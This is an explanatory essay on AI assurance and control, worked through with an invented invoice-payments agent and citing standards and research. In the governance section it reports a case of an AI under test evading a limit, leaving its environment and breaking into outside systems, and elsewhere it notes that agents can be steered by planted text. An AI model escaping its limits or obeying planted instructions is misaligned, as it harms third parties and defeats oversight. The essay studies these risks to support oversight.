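# Showing that an AI system is under control: what documentation, explanations and assurance can prove

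## What control, assurance and transparency mean

An organisation that builds, buys or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have to show other people that the system is under control. A customer may ask before signing a contract, or a regulator before a product goes on sale. In an invented example, a company pays its suppliers using an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal and selects its own steps. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and sends the money. It can pay up to 10,000 euros per invoice without anyone's approval and handles 1,000 invoices a working day, so it could pay out up to 10 million euros a day without anyone looking at a payment. If the finance director says the agent is under control, what would she have to show?

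She could hand over a manual, last month's payment log, or the agent's written reasons for each payment. She could also show the visitor the minutes of the committee that approved the agent, or press a stop button while the visitor watches. These support quite different claims, and much of the trouble in the field comes from mistaking one for another.

The demand for proof is older than AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) begins its account of safety engineering with the Code of Hammurabi, which nearly 4,000 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house fell on its owner. Modern safety engineers have to argue that an aircraft is safe before it flies, and they do so in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's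 *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) traces transparency's use as a tool of governance to a different source, the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Lawmakers now apply these ideas to AI. European Union policy stresses risk assessment and auditing, and in 2023 the UK government gave its regulators five principles, including safety, accountability and "appropriate" transparency and explainability, to interpret in their own sectors.

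### The terms

For the finance director, control means that named people can keep a system within stated limits, and can notice, stop and correct departures from them. ISO and IEC, which jointly write international standards for information technology, set out the engineering core of this idea in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). In that specification, controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting the difference. To make this possible, the system must be able to show its state to its controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Somebody must therefore be able to see what the payments agent has paid and is about to pay, and the agent must halt when instructed. ISO/IEC allows the controller to be a person or another external agent, such as monitoring software. But anyone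 claiming control to an outsider has to identify a person, since somebody has to answer for the result.

The same specification defines "out of control" narrowly, as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. An agent that obeys every instruction while paying a fraudster does not meet that definition. But if nobody has noticed the fraud, the finance director could hardly call the agent under control. Control is also different from good performance. In an example from ISO/IEC, a lending system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed at its task without entering an unsafe state. The same is true of a payments agent that holds back a valid invoice.

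Governance is the set of rules, roles and decisions by which an organisation directs a system and answers for it. It covers, for example, who may raise the 10,000-euro limit and who is called at night. The UK government uses the word more widely, to include laws, institutions and social norms. The word "control" can cause confusion because accountants use "a control" for a single safeguard, such as a second signature, while risk managers use "control" for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. The "controls in place" listed in an audit report are safeguards, and listing them does not show that anyone can stop the agent.

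Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, and also the work of producing that confidence. A customer can trust a supplier for no reason, but justifying that trust costs money. Each claim applies to an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, users, tools and conditions it covers. Evidence that the payments agent handles English invoices from existing suppliers doesn't justify confidence that it handles Polish invoices from new ones.

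Transparency means that information about a system, and about how people made it and run it, is available to those who need it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) requires an organisation to make appropriate information "available" to stakeholders. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "communicated" instead, so posting long documents on a server might no longer be enough. What counts as appropriate depends on the reader. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report of a discussion among regulators, companies and academics in Singapore, points out that publishing the complete source code would do little for most users, who can't read it. They need to know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and whom to contact when it goes wrong. A regulator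 needs evidence of legal compliance. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies items of information by their relevance to different stakeholders.

Documentation is the written record of what a system is for, how people built and tested it, and how they operate it. It is a common way to make a system transparent, though engineers can also do this by answering questions. Documentation only provides transparency if people can access it.

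Explainability is the ability to give people understandable reasons for a system's outputs. The definition ISO/IEC uses requires the reasons to be comprehensible to "a given human audience", so an explanation that satisfies an accountant may be useless to a supplier. Chen gives the example of Alice, whose bank uses an AI system to reject her loan application. Transparency lets Alice know that a machine assessed her and on what kind of data, while explainability lets her know which factors counted against her, so that she can challenge the decision or improve her next application. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output, but Alice cannot tell whether hers does or merely sounds right.

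Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Usage is unsettled, as ISO/IEC acknowledges, and writers discuss the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching text from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides transparency into two parts: interpretability and the ability to justify both the design process and the outcome. Larsson and colleagues instead treat explanation as one of four facets of transparency, along with how people present the information, the audience's capacity to use it, and the legal trade-off with secrecy.

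The term "black box" has a similar problem. ISO/IEC splits it into a closed box, from which a program can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box, whose workings are not intelligible in themselves. A model rented over the internet is a closed box to the company renting it. The developer has all of the model's parameters, but the model may still be opaque to it, and more access will not make the workings intelligible.

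### Having one without the others

Suppose that several companies run the payments agent. A company in Lyon has documented the agent's purpose, data, tests and known weaknesses, and has published the file, so it is also transparent. But the agent runs on a contractor's account, and nobody at the company has the password needed to stop it. A company in Cork does not know why its agent acts as it does. However, its bank rejects any transfer above 10,000 euros and any transfer to an account outside a list that two employees maintain, and either employee can freeze the account within a minute. At a company in Turin, the agent attaches a clear paragraph of reasons to every payment, but nobody has checked whether these paragraphs are faithful. A company in Ghent has a policy, a named owner and a committee with quarterly minutes, but has never tested the agent. If a laboratory traced the exact computation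 by which the model reads an account number, it would achieve a high degree of interpretability, but this would not give anyone a way to stop a payment.

Assurance and control can each exist without the other. An auditor who visits Lyon can establish beyond reasonable doubt that nobody there is able to stop the agent, which is strong assurance that control is missing. A shopkeeper who watches an agent pay five invoices a week may have it under control but have no evidence to show anybody else.

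People can control an AI system without understanding how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI system flying an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses the boundary. Engineers can therefore have strong grounds for believing that the aircraft will stay inside without knowing anything about how the AI system flies it. ISO/IEC notes more generally that controllability can be important where the underlying technique does not allow full explainability.

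This works only for limits that simple equipment can check, such as position or the size of a payment. A self-driving car is a harder case, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, because a safeguard against collisions has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires another learned system. Cork has the same problem. Its bank can check the amount and the recipient but not whether the goods arrived, so it would pay a false invoice for 9,900 euros from a listed supplier. The company controls how much each payment can be and where the money can go but, on this evidence, not whether the money is owed.

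Chen makes a milder case that understanding is optional, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin correctly long before they fully understood how it works, and that patients needed to know only the dose and the precautions. The point seems right but limited, because the doctors had a long record of patients taking the same drug, and a company whose agent received a new model last month has no such record.

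### Why learned systems strain the older methods

Classical assurance of safety-critical software depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, write specifications for how it will do so, and then build it. They must check that the requirements ensure safety in the expected environment, that the specifications satisfy the requirements, and that the finished program satisfies the specifications. They must also check that anything in the program that does not derive from the requirements is harmless.

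An ordinary payments program can go through all of this. If payments above 10,000 euros must wait for approval, a reviewer can find the line of code that applies the rule. A learned model has no such line, because developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until it performs well on examples, in the hope that it will perform well on similar ones. ISO/IEC describes AI of this type as encoding information implicitly and producing outputs with a given probability of error. There is usually no detailed specification to compare the weights with, so the middle of the chain is missing.

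The last check is no easier to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions and installs a whole software library to get them. Somebody then has to show that the rest of the library does no harm. A payments agent built on a general-purpose language model is an extreme example of the same problem, because the model can also write software, argue a case and imitate a supplier's tone, none of which was in the requirements.

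Behaviour also depends on data and context in ways that are hard to foresee. Researchers have drastically changed an image classifier's answers by altering images in ways that no human observer can see. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car struck a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading. The payments agent's model reads the invoice as text, so an odd sentence in the footer may alter what the agent does next. ISO/IEC concludes that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so the system can always have states that its designers failed to identify.

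A test result is evidence about one version of a system. The supplier may later replace the model, the company may reword the agent's instructions, and some systems keep learning during operation. With conventional software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and retest the part that changed. But two versions of a model may differ in nearly every weight, and an engineer cannot tell from those differences how the model's behaviour will change.

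Agents are harder to assure because their sequence of actions is not fixed. If an invoice doesn't match its order, the payments agent might search a mailbox, query the supplier database, or write to the supplier and ask for new bank details. Assurance then has to cover a large set of possible paths that nobody has listed. Some steps are also irreversible. ISO/IEC warns that a change of state can have side effects that nobody can undo, and money sent to a fraudster's account is a likely example.

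People often call such agents autonomous, meaning that they work for long stretches without help. ISO/IEC vocabulary defines an autonomous system more strictly, as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls a system under such constraint "heteronomous". By this definition, showing that an agent is under control means showing that it is not autonomous.

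Engineers can respond by trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler safeguards, as in the aircraft example, or by trying to justify confidence in the learned part itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first the dependability perspective and the second the trustworthiness perspective, and regard them as ends of a spectrum. They favour dependability, but accept that both are necessary when the safeguards need AI to perceive their surroundings.

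### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Evidence for any claim can be about the product, meaning how the system behaves, or the process, meaning how people built and manage it. Product evidence includes test results, payment logs and a demonstration that the halt instruction works. Process evidence includes the record of where the training data came from, the name of the person who reviewed the last change, and Ghent's committee minutes.

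The UK government makes the same distinction between technical standards. In a bias audit, a management standard covers the organisation's procedures for fair design, while a performance standard covers how much bias the system may show and still go into use. The Alan Turing Institute similarly separates process-based explanations, which show that a team followed good practice throughout, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. An explanation of who is responsible for a system is entirely process-based, so it can be accurate and complete even if the system is an agent that pays the wrong people.

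Process evidence is indirect. Ghent's minutes show that a committee met. To get from there to the claim that the agent rarely pays a false invoice, one needs the further premise that teams who work in this way tend to produce agents that behave well. Commercial aviation has a safety record that supports a premise of this kind, and Bloomfield and Rushby appeal to it. Agents built on language models are too recent to have one. (Whether good governance leads to an understanding of the system, or has to start from it, is a matter on which practitioners disagree.)

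Product evidence is more direct, but it covers only what somebody observed. Last month's log covers only last month's invoices and the version of the agent in use then. Process evidence can help a little with later versions. If the company can show that it repeats its tests after every change of model, there is some reason to expect that it will run the same tests on next month's version.

The finance director's stop button needs both kinds of evidence. When she presses it in front of a visitor and the payments stop, the visitor has product evidence that the button works. He still doesn't know who is on duty at three in the morning, or whether that person would recognise a reason to press it, so he would also want to see the rota and the record of the last few drills.

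## Two views of where transparency comes from

Suppose the finance director has three months and two colleagues to prepare for her visitor. She could have them set the agent's limits, name an owner, switch on logging and run tests, and expect to answer the visitor's questions from the resulting file. Or she could have them first find out how the agent works and how it goes wrong, because people who don't know this may choose the wrong limits and tests. Practitioners disagree about where she should start. Those who take the governance-first view think transparency results from good control. Those who take the understanding-first view think nobody can show that a system is under control without knowing why it behaves acceptably, and that records are no substitute for that knowledge.

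### Governance first

At the end of April 2026 a panel at Milipol TechX, a public-safety technology event in Singapore, discussed whether anyone can trust a black box. The speakers came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, the National University of Singapore and three companies, Resaro, Thoughtworks and Temus. According to GovInsider's *Beyond explainability*, they broadly agreed that trust in high-stakes AI depends less on explaining the model than on governing the system around it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

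1. Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its outputs, and models become harder to interpret as they become more capable.
2. Outsiders do not need such an explanation. They need to know when an organisation uses AI and for what, where the system's limits lie, and what they can do when it gets something wrong.
3. An organisation that sets limits, tests and monitors its system, keeps records and makes people answer for the results will produce this information along the way.
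4. Therefore an organisation that governs its system well can give outsiders the transparency they need without explaining the model.

The panel put the argument less formally, but the conclusion depends on each of these steps. The governance it had in mind included engineering work as well as written policy. Engineers would build in test harnesses, audit trails and hard constraints. For an agent, they would also record its permissions, the tools it used and the data it opened.

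ISACA, an international association of auditors and security specialists, published a commentary in 2026 that takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on proof. The commentary argues that most organisations can produce AI policies and committees, but few can demonstrate that their AI is under control. It draws on cybersecurity, where a policy describes an intention and assurance has to show that the safeguards exist, work, and keep working as the technology changes.

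Many of these people have something to sell. The GovInsider article ends with a notice for Thoughtworks, which helps governments build "governance foundations". GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed*, a second account of the panel, carries Resaro's byline and promotes the company's testing platform and its agreement with a Singapore government agency. ISACA labels its commentary a sponsored post from QA, a training firm, and its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) advertises three of ISACA's own AI credentials. The other side has interests too. Bloomfield signed *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), written with Rushby, as a member of both a university and Adelard, an assurance consultancy. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they do make agreement on a panel weak evidence. The organisers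 of such events don't all agree either. Milipol Qatar calls transparency and explainability the foundation of AI adoption and insists that AI in policing and counter-terrorism cannot remain a black box.

Few people dispute that nobody can fully explain a large model, and many outsiders, such as a supplier whose invoice the agent refused, can plausibly do without such an explanation. But the visitor has to judge whether 10,000 euros is a sensible limit and whether the tests covered the right faults, so he needs some idea of how the agent can fail.

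The weakest step is the one from governing a system to informing outsiders about it. An organisation can govern its system closely and still keep its records private. Good records make disclosure easy, but somebody still has to insist on it. The records also contain only what somebody thought to include.

Suppose the agent compares each invoice with its order but isn't designed to check whether the company has already paid for that order. A supplier who sends the same bill twice, under two invoice numbers, will be paid twice. If two invoices in every thousand are repeats, averaging 4,000 euros, the company loses 160,000 euros in a month of 20 working days. The file would still show nothing wrong. The log contains 20,000 payments, all within the limit and all to approved accounts. The test report is correct that the agent matches invoices to orders. The committee's minutes contain no incidents,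 because suppliers who are paid twice rarely report it.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale with Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which Bloomfield and Rushby include among their examples of system failure. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators over shortfalls that Horizon had reported, and courts convicted them, although faults in the system could produce such shortfalls. GovInsider's practical test for an agency is whether it can stand behind the outcome, but the Post Office stood behind Horizon's figures for years.

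A defender of the governance-first view will reply that this is bad governance, and that good governance includes looking for faults nobody has reported. The panel's members seem to agree. April Chin, Resaro's co-chief executive, wanted engineers to know a system's decision boundaries and the rare cases in which it "fails silently or suddenly". Resaro's *The Full Inventory* warns that procedures can exist without working, and that human oversight in name only often goes unnoticed until there is an accident or a lawsuit. The ISACA commentary goes further and concedes that organisations cannot govern technology they do not understand. It describes how, in July 2026, AI that OpenAI was testing got round a limit the company had set. In thousands of actions over several days, the AI left its intended environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts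 AI models.

This is a fair reply, but it gives up the claim that transparency follows from governance. If good governance requires people to know how the system fails, someone has to investigate those failures, because keeping good records does not produce that knowledge as a by-product. Governance of this quality is also rarer than the argument assumes. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,400 professionals, reports limited human oversight of AI decisions and uncertainty about who is accountable for harm.

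### Understanding first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the opposite view in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They hold that, besides testing a system, engineers have to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties required of it.

Knowing how a system works lets a reviewer extend test results to cases she hasn't tested. If an ordinary program applies the 10,000-euro limit, a reviewer who has read the relevant line of code needs only a few tests, such as 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 euros, because she knows the program treats 7,350 euros the same way as 9,999. The same tests provide much less evidence about a language model instructed to apply the limit. The model might get all three right and still let through 14,000 euros when the invoice is marked "urgent, already approved". Without knowledge of the mechanism, each test supports a claim only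 about cases like the one tested, and nobody can say exactly which cases are alike.

This matters most for rare failures. A fault that affects one in 100,000 invoices would occur two or three times a year with this agent, and a test on a few hundred invoices would almost certainly miss it.

Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as a black box and guard it from outside, as they do with their unmanned aircraft, because they think that attempts to make the model itself trustworthy usually yield little credible assurance. Developers train language models to suppress harmful or useless outputs, but the defects are so numerous and individually rare that some will survive both training and careful instructions. People therefore have to understand the system rather than the model's inner workings: what the model can reach, what checks its output, and what happens when it is wrong.

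Diagnosing and preventing the double payments, for example, doesn't require anyone to explain the model. A sketch of which records the agent can read shows that it never sees the payment history, and a short conventional program that refuses a second payment against the same order would close the gap.

Neither view depends on explaining the model in full, so the two are closer than they sound. They differ over where the limits and tests come from. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to start with the system's purpose, identify the harms it could do, estimate their size, and use these to work out how dependable it must be. Someone following only the governance-first argument could produce a complete file with limits taken from the old approval policy for human clerks and tests taken from the supplier's brochure.

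One difficulty with the understanding-first view is that understanding each part of a system does not guarantee understanding of the whole. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The software did what its specification required, and two aircraft crashed. A second difficulty, which the company in Cork ran into, is that simple outside checks cover only some tasks. Engineers can probe some of the rest by running several instances of a model with slightly different inputs, for example the same invoice under two suppliers' names. But suppose a consultant bills the company 6,000 euros "for advice in March". Checking that bill means judging whether the consultant gave the advice and whether it was worth the price. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is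 hard to specify and check for open-ended office work of this kind. On their own principles, then, there may be no way to assure an agent that settles such bills alone. The finance director would have to send them to a person or knowingly accept the risk.

### The comparison with human staff

Requiring full understanding would also rule out people and most software. An experienced clerk often can't say in detail how they spot a suspicious invoice, and nobody else can either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who suggest that this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

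This is a strong objection to banning the agent until its developer can explain every output. Bloomfield and Rushby don't ask for that, so the objection has little force against them. They would limit what the agent can do and check its work, much as a sensible company does with a new clerk.

The comparison also leaves out the arrangements that surround human staff. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, grants that "no one inspects a coworker's neurons" but points out that a clerk who signs for a payment can be questioned and dismissed, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation arranges it. Meetings and audits evolved to suit the pace of human work, but the agent does the work of 20 clerks handling 50 invoices a day each, and a single bad habit affects all of it. Outsiders can also steer an agent by planting text in what it reads, which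 is easier than deceiving a trained employee. And people often say when they are unsure, while a language model writes with much the same fluency whether or not it has good grounds. Dykstra argues that institutions took centuries to build the arrangements that let us rely on people we don't fully understand, and that software agents come without them. He does not conclude that people are safe and software is not. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people, though only in certain kinds of situation.

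### Transparency as a means to accountability

Both views are about how an organisation comes to have the right information, not what an outsider can do with it. Legal scholars who study public bodies treat transparency as only the first stage of accountability. A court, a parliament or an auditor must then take up the information, demand a justification, and be able to impose consequences if the answer is poor. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. When parents challenged its results, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, so nobody could justify the results to them.

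Publishing more information does not necessarily make organisations more accountable. In *AI and transparency*, Aula and Erkkilä (2024) observe that calls for transparency often assume a link with accountability, but the relationship is complicated. Most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge an algorithmic decision, so organisations' disclosures often have no critical audience. Selective disclosure can even give people a false sense of security.

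Aula and Erkkilä also separate accountability from trust, which organisations often give as their reason for being transparent. An organisation that publishes to win trust wants people to accept its system, and even a brochure can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Chin told the Singapore panel that when people talk about explainability or transparency, "ultimately what we want is better confidence in the way AI is ...". She presumably meant justified confidence, since she also called for systematic testing.

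The finance director could send the same file to her suppliers and to an internal auditor. A supplier whom the agent has wrongly refused can read the file but do little about the refusal. The auditor can ask why refusals have doubled since June and has the authority to suspend the agent if nobody knows. Accountability therefore depends on who receives the file and what powers they have, as well as on what the file contains.

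### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, proposes a position between the two views. He argues that anyone who runs a large system will always understand it only partially, and that the choice is whether somebody is accountable for the limits of that understanding. He calls partial understanding accountable if it meets six conditions, which he presents as necessary.

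| Condition | What it requires | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | Each claim states what it covers and what must be true for it to hold | The tests cover English invoices from existing suppliers and assume a correct order database |
| Inspectable evidence | People can check the evidence independently of the system that made the claim | Bank records and delivery notes back up the agent's own summary |
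| Assigned responsibility | A person or role accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty | The finance director signs for the 10,000-euro limit |
| Visible residual unknowns | The organisation records what it has not tested or cannot explain, with an owner and a response | Nobody has tested Polish invoices, so a clerk approves them |
| Actionability | Each person gets information that he or she can act on | The employee on night duty sees pending payments and can freeze them |
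| Temporal maintenance | The organisation notices when a change has undermined old evidence | After a change of model the limit drops until the team repeats the tests |

Much of this is what a good governance programme would contain anyway. The conditions about evidence and unknowns make it stricter. Dykstra allows an AI system to help produce evidence, but its assertion that an action was correct does not count as sufficient. If an agent does the work, writes the tests and summarises the results, he regards the outcome as a polished form of self-attestation. The company in Turin, whose agent attaches reasons to every payment, therefore has claims that somebody must still compare with independent records. (Researchers have run experiments on whether such reasons are faithful, but Dykstra's objection would apply even if they usually were.)

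He is equally strict about human oversight. A person who approves an agent's actions provides accountability only if they have enough evidence, time and authority to refuse. If the finance director made one employee approve all 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day, the employee would have less than 29 seconds for each. Dykstra calls somebody in this position a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they cannot judge or stop.

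A company could meet all six conditions and still have an agent that is not under control. Its register might state that nobody knows how often the agent pays twice for the same order, name the finance director as the owner of that gap, and schedule a review for the spring. The company would have been honest about the problem and made someone answerable for it, but the duplicate payments would continue. Dykstra accepts that the conditions do not guarantee security, and he treats the decision to accept a risk as a separate matter. His account therefore helps to settle what an organisation should know about its own ignorance and who should be told, but not how much ignorance is acceptable.

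There is also no way yet to measure whether an organisation meets the conditions. Dykstra suggests some possible measures, including how quickly the organisation notices that old evidence no longer applies, but admits that without one the idea may remain merely appealing. He supports the idea with argument and three illustrative examples, and has not tried it in a working organisation.

Still, the register of unknowns suggests how the finance director might use her three months. Her two colleagues could spend the first fortnight listing every way the agent might pay money the company does not owe, and noting beside each the limit, test or record that would reveal it. The double payment would be near the top of the list, with no limit, test or record to reveal it.

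## Turning "under control" into claims that evidence can support

Suppose the visitor discovers the double payments and tells the finance director that two invoices in every thousand are repeats. She could reply that 99.8 per cent of the payments are fine, that the clerks made mistakes too, or that the suppliers will return the money. If she claims only that the agent is "under control", neither of them can tell whether he has disproved her claim.

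*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as "a true/false statement about a property of a particular object". Auditors follow a similar rule in *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts (text available from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2015). It requires suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks to measure against, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Criteria must be reliable, so that different auditors would measure the same thing in much the same way. They must also be complete, which means including anything that would change a reader's decision. Criteria that cover the size and destination of each payment, but not whether the company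 has already made it, are incomplete.

The finance director can test her wording before she gathers any evidence by writing down what would make her withdraw the claim. If she can't think of anything, she doesn't yet have a claim that evidence can test.

### What the claim has to name

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. An agent that moves money needs the same treatment. The finance director might write:

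> From 1 April to 30 June, version 3.2 of the payments agent, running on the model our supplier released in February, handles invoices in English from existing suppliers. It can read invoices, orders and delivery notes, e-mail suppliers and send payments to the bank. It cannot edit the list of approved accounts. It may pay up to 10,000 euros per invoice without approval, and the head of accounts must approve anything larger. In this period it makes fewer than 1 unauthorised payment per 10,000 invoices.

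The version number has to cover more than the model, because new filters, tools or data sources can also change what a system does, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The claim should also lapse if the supplier substitutes another model. Lee and colleagues note that a company that rents its model may be unable to prevent this.

The tools and permissions determine the worst the agent can do. If it could edit the list of approved accounts, a rule that it pays only approved accounts would restrict it very little. The operating domain (English invoices, existing suppliers) determines which test results are relevant. The authority structure sets out who may approve a payment, raise the limit or stop the agent, and without it nobody can tell which payments were unauthorised.

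A failure rate needs a definition of failure, a denominator and a period. At 1,000 invoices a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of one unauthorised payment every ten working days. Chance can distort the rate over a short period, so a single unauthorised payment makes it 1 in 1,000 for that day, and a lucky week makes it zero. A quarter of 60 working days has 60,000 invoices, so a claim that the quarterly rate is below 1 in 10,000 would be false at the sixth unauthorised payment.

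### The four subclaims

That paragraph covers how often the agent pays wrongly. Control, as defined at the outset, also requires people to notice departures, stop them and correct them. So the finance director splits her claim into four:

1. The company has set limits for the agent, and something outside the agent enforces them.
2. The agent pays fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000 without authority.
3. Someone notices any departure from the limits, or any unauthorised payment, within an hour.
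4. A named person can stop the agent and reverse its payments.

The first subclaim includes no failure rate because a bank can reject every transfer above 10,000 euros that lacks an approval. A single such transfer that gets through refutes the subclaim.

The second depends on what "without authority" means. If it means "above the limit or to an unapproved account", the double payments all have authority and the agent passes. If it means that the company did not owe the money, the agent fails, since two in a thousand is 20 times the permitted rate. The visitor cares about the second meaning, which is much harder to check because somebody has to establish for each payment that the company ordered the goods, received them and had not already paid.

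An ordinary log may not be enough for this. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used 64 artificial cases to test whether an agent's records could answer questions about a particular decision, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that records can answer such questions because a log exists. Simple checks that looked only for a trace, or for records in the right format, overstated what the records could establish in 75 per cent of cases. A more detailed method never overstated it but was only 56 per cent accurate. This is one researcher's preprint, with synthetic cases and labels that follow from how he built them, so the percentages are weak evidence about real companies. The same problem could still arise with the payments agent, whose log could record a payment of 6,000 euros but not which delivery it was for.

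To test the third subclaim, somebody has to look for departures independently, or plant a few and time the response. If the finance director measures only how quickly her staff noticed the departures they caught, she leaves out those they never noticed, and the double payments would not affect her average. She should also specify that the hour starts when the payment leaves, not when an alert appears. One late discovery would refute a claim about "any" departure, so if she means 95 in 100, she should write that instead.

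The fourth subclaim combines two abilities, and staff may not have the second, which is reversing a payment. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money. But if the company holds each payment for two hours before releasing it, staff can reverse it by cancelling it, and a person who notices within one hour has another hour to act. Without the delay, the agent and the staff could do everything subclaims 3 and 4 require of them, and the money could still be lost.

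Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the subclaims in an assurance case should normally entail the claim above them, since otherwise there is a gap in the reasoning. The four subclaims here don't entail that the agent is under control, because it can e-mail suppliers and could send one supplier's bank details to another without making a wrong payment. The finance director must either add a fifth subclaim about information or narrow the main claim to "the agent's payments are under control". For simplicity, she narrows the claim and puts the e-mails on her register of unknowns.

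### How strong the proof has to be

Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurance case should judge both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities. "Fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000" describes how safe the system is, while "We are 95 per cent confident of this" describes confidence in that figure and can be read as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. A company's evidence may be strong or weak whether its claim is modest or ambitious.

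The threshold can be calculated from the loss the board is willing to accept. If that is 100,000 euros a year and a wrong payment averages 4,000 euros, the agent can make 25 wrong payments a year. It handles 250,000 invoices over 250 working days, so the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The double payments alone would come to 500 a year and cost 2 million euros. But this calculation assumes that errors are spread over the year. If an update made the agent pay every invoice wrongly for one hour of an eight-hour day, it would make 125 wrong payments, five times the year's allowance, possibly before anyone noticed. A failure rate therefore can't replace the third and fourth subclaims.

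Whether a harm can be reversed matters as much as its size. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between harms that people can recover from at a tolerable loss and harms they cannot undo, such as the loss of secret information. Someone can correct a wrong payment in a few minutes while it is still in the two-hour queue. If the agent e-mails out a supplier's bank details, no one can undo the disclosure. The company should therefore want stronger evidence about the e-mails than about the payments, even though the e-mails move no money.

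At the far end of the scale, engineers may have to show that an aircraft system's probability of critical failure is below one in a billion per hour. Nobody gets there by testing an ordinary program more diligently. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence requirements differ by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems, and that critical systems need different methods of development and justification. If a company needed its agent to be wrong only once in 10 million invoices, it would probably have to change the design, for example by adding an independent check, before it spent more on testing. (How many tests a given rate requires is a calculation for later.)

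Bloomfield and Rushby say that what counts as a tolerable risk is a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. An engineer can estimate a risk but has no special standing to decide whether other people should tolerate it. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it makes such decisions. Tolerance also varies with the technology. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that the risk of being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than the same risk from a human driver.

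If the agent pays out only the company's own money, the board can reasonably decide whether to accept the risk. If the company handles wages for other firms, those firms' employees bear part of the risk, and the board can't accept it on their behalf. A bank or regulator may then require an independent assurance report, and ISAE 3000 explicitly recognises this possibility.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

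Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. In both cases, the auditor tries to reduce engagement risk, which is the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.

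In a reasonable assurance report on the second subclaim, the auditor might give the opinion that the agent made fewer than six unauthorised payments in the quarter. In a limited assurance report, the auditor would state that they came across nothing to suggest it made six or more. These similar-sounding conclusions require quite different work. For limited assurance, the auditor may largely interview staff and compare quarterly totals, and check a small sample of payments. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant safeguards and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the people responsible. An auditor who intends to rely on a safeguard must also test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked as designed throughout the period.

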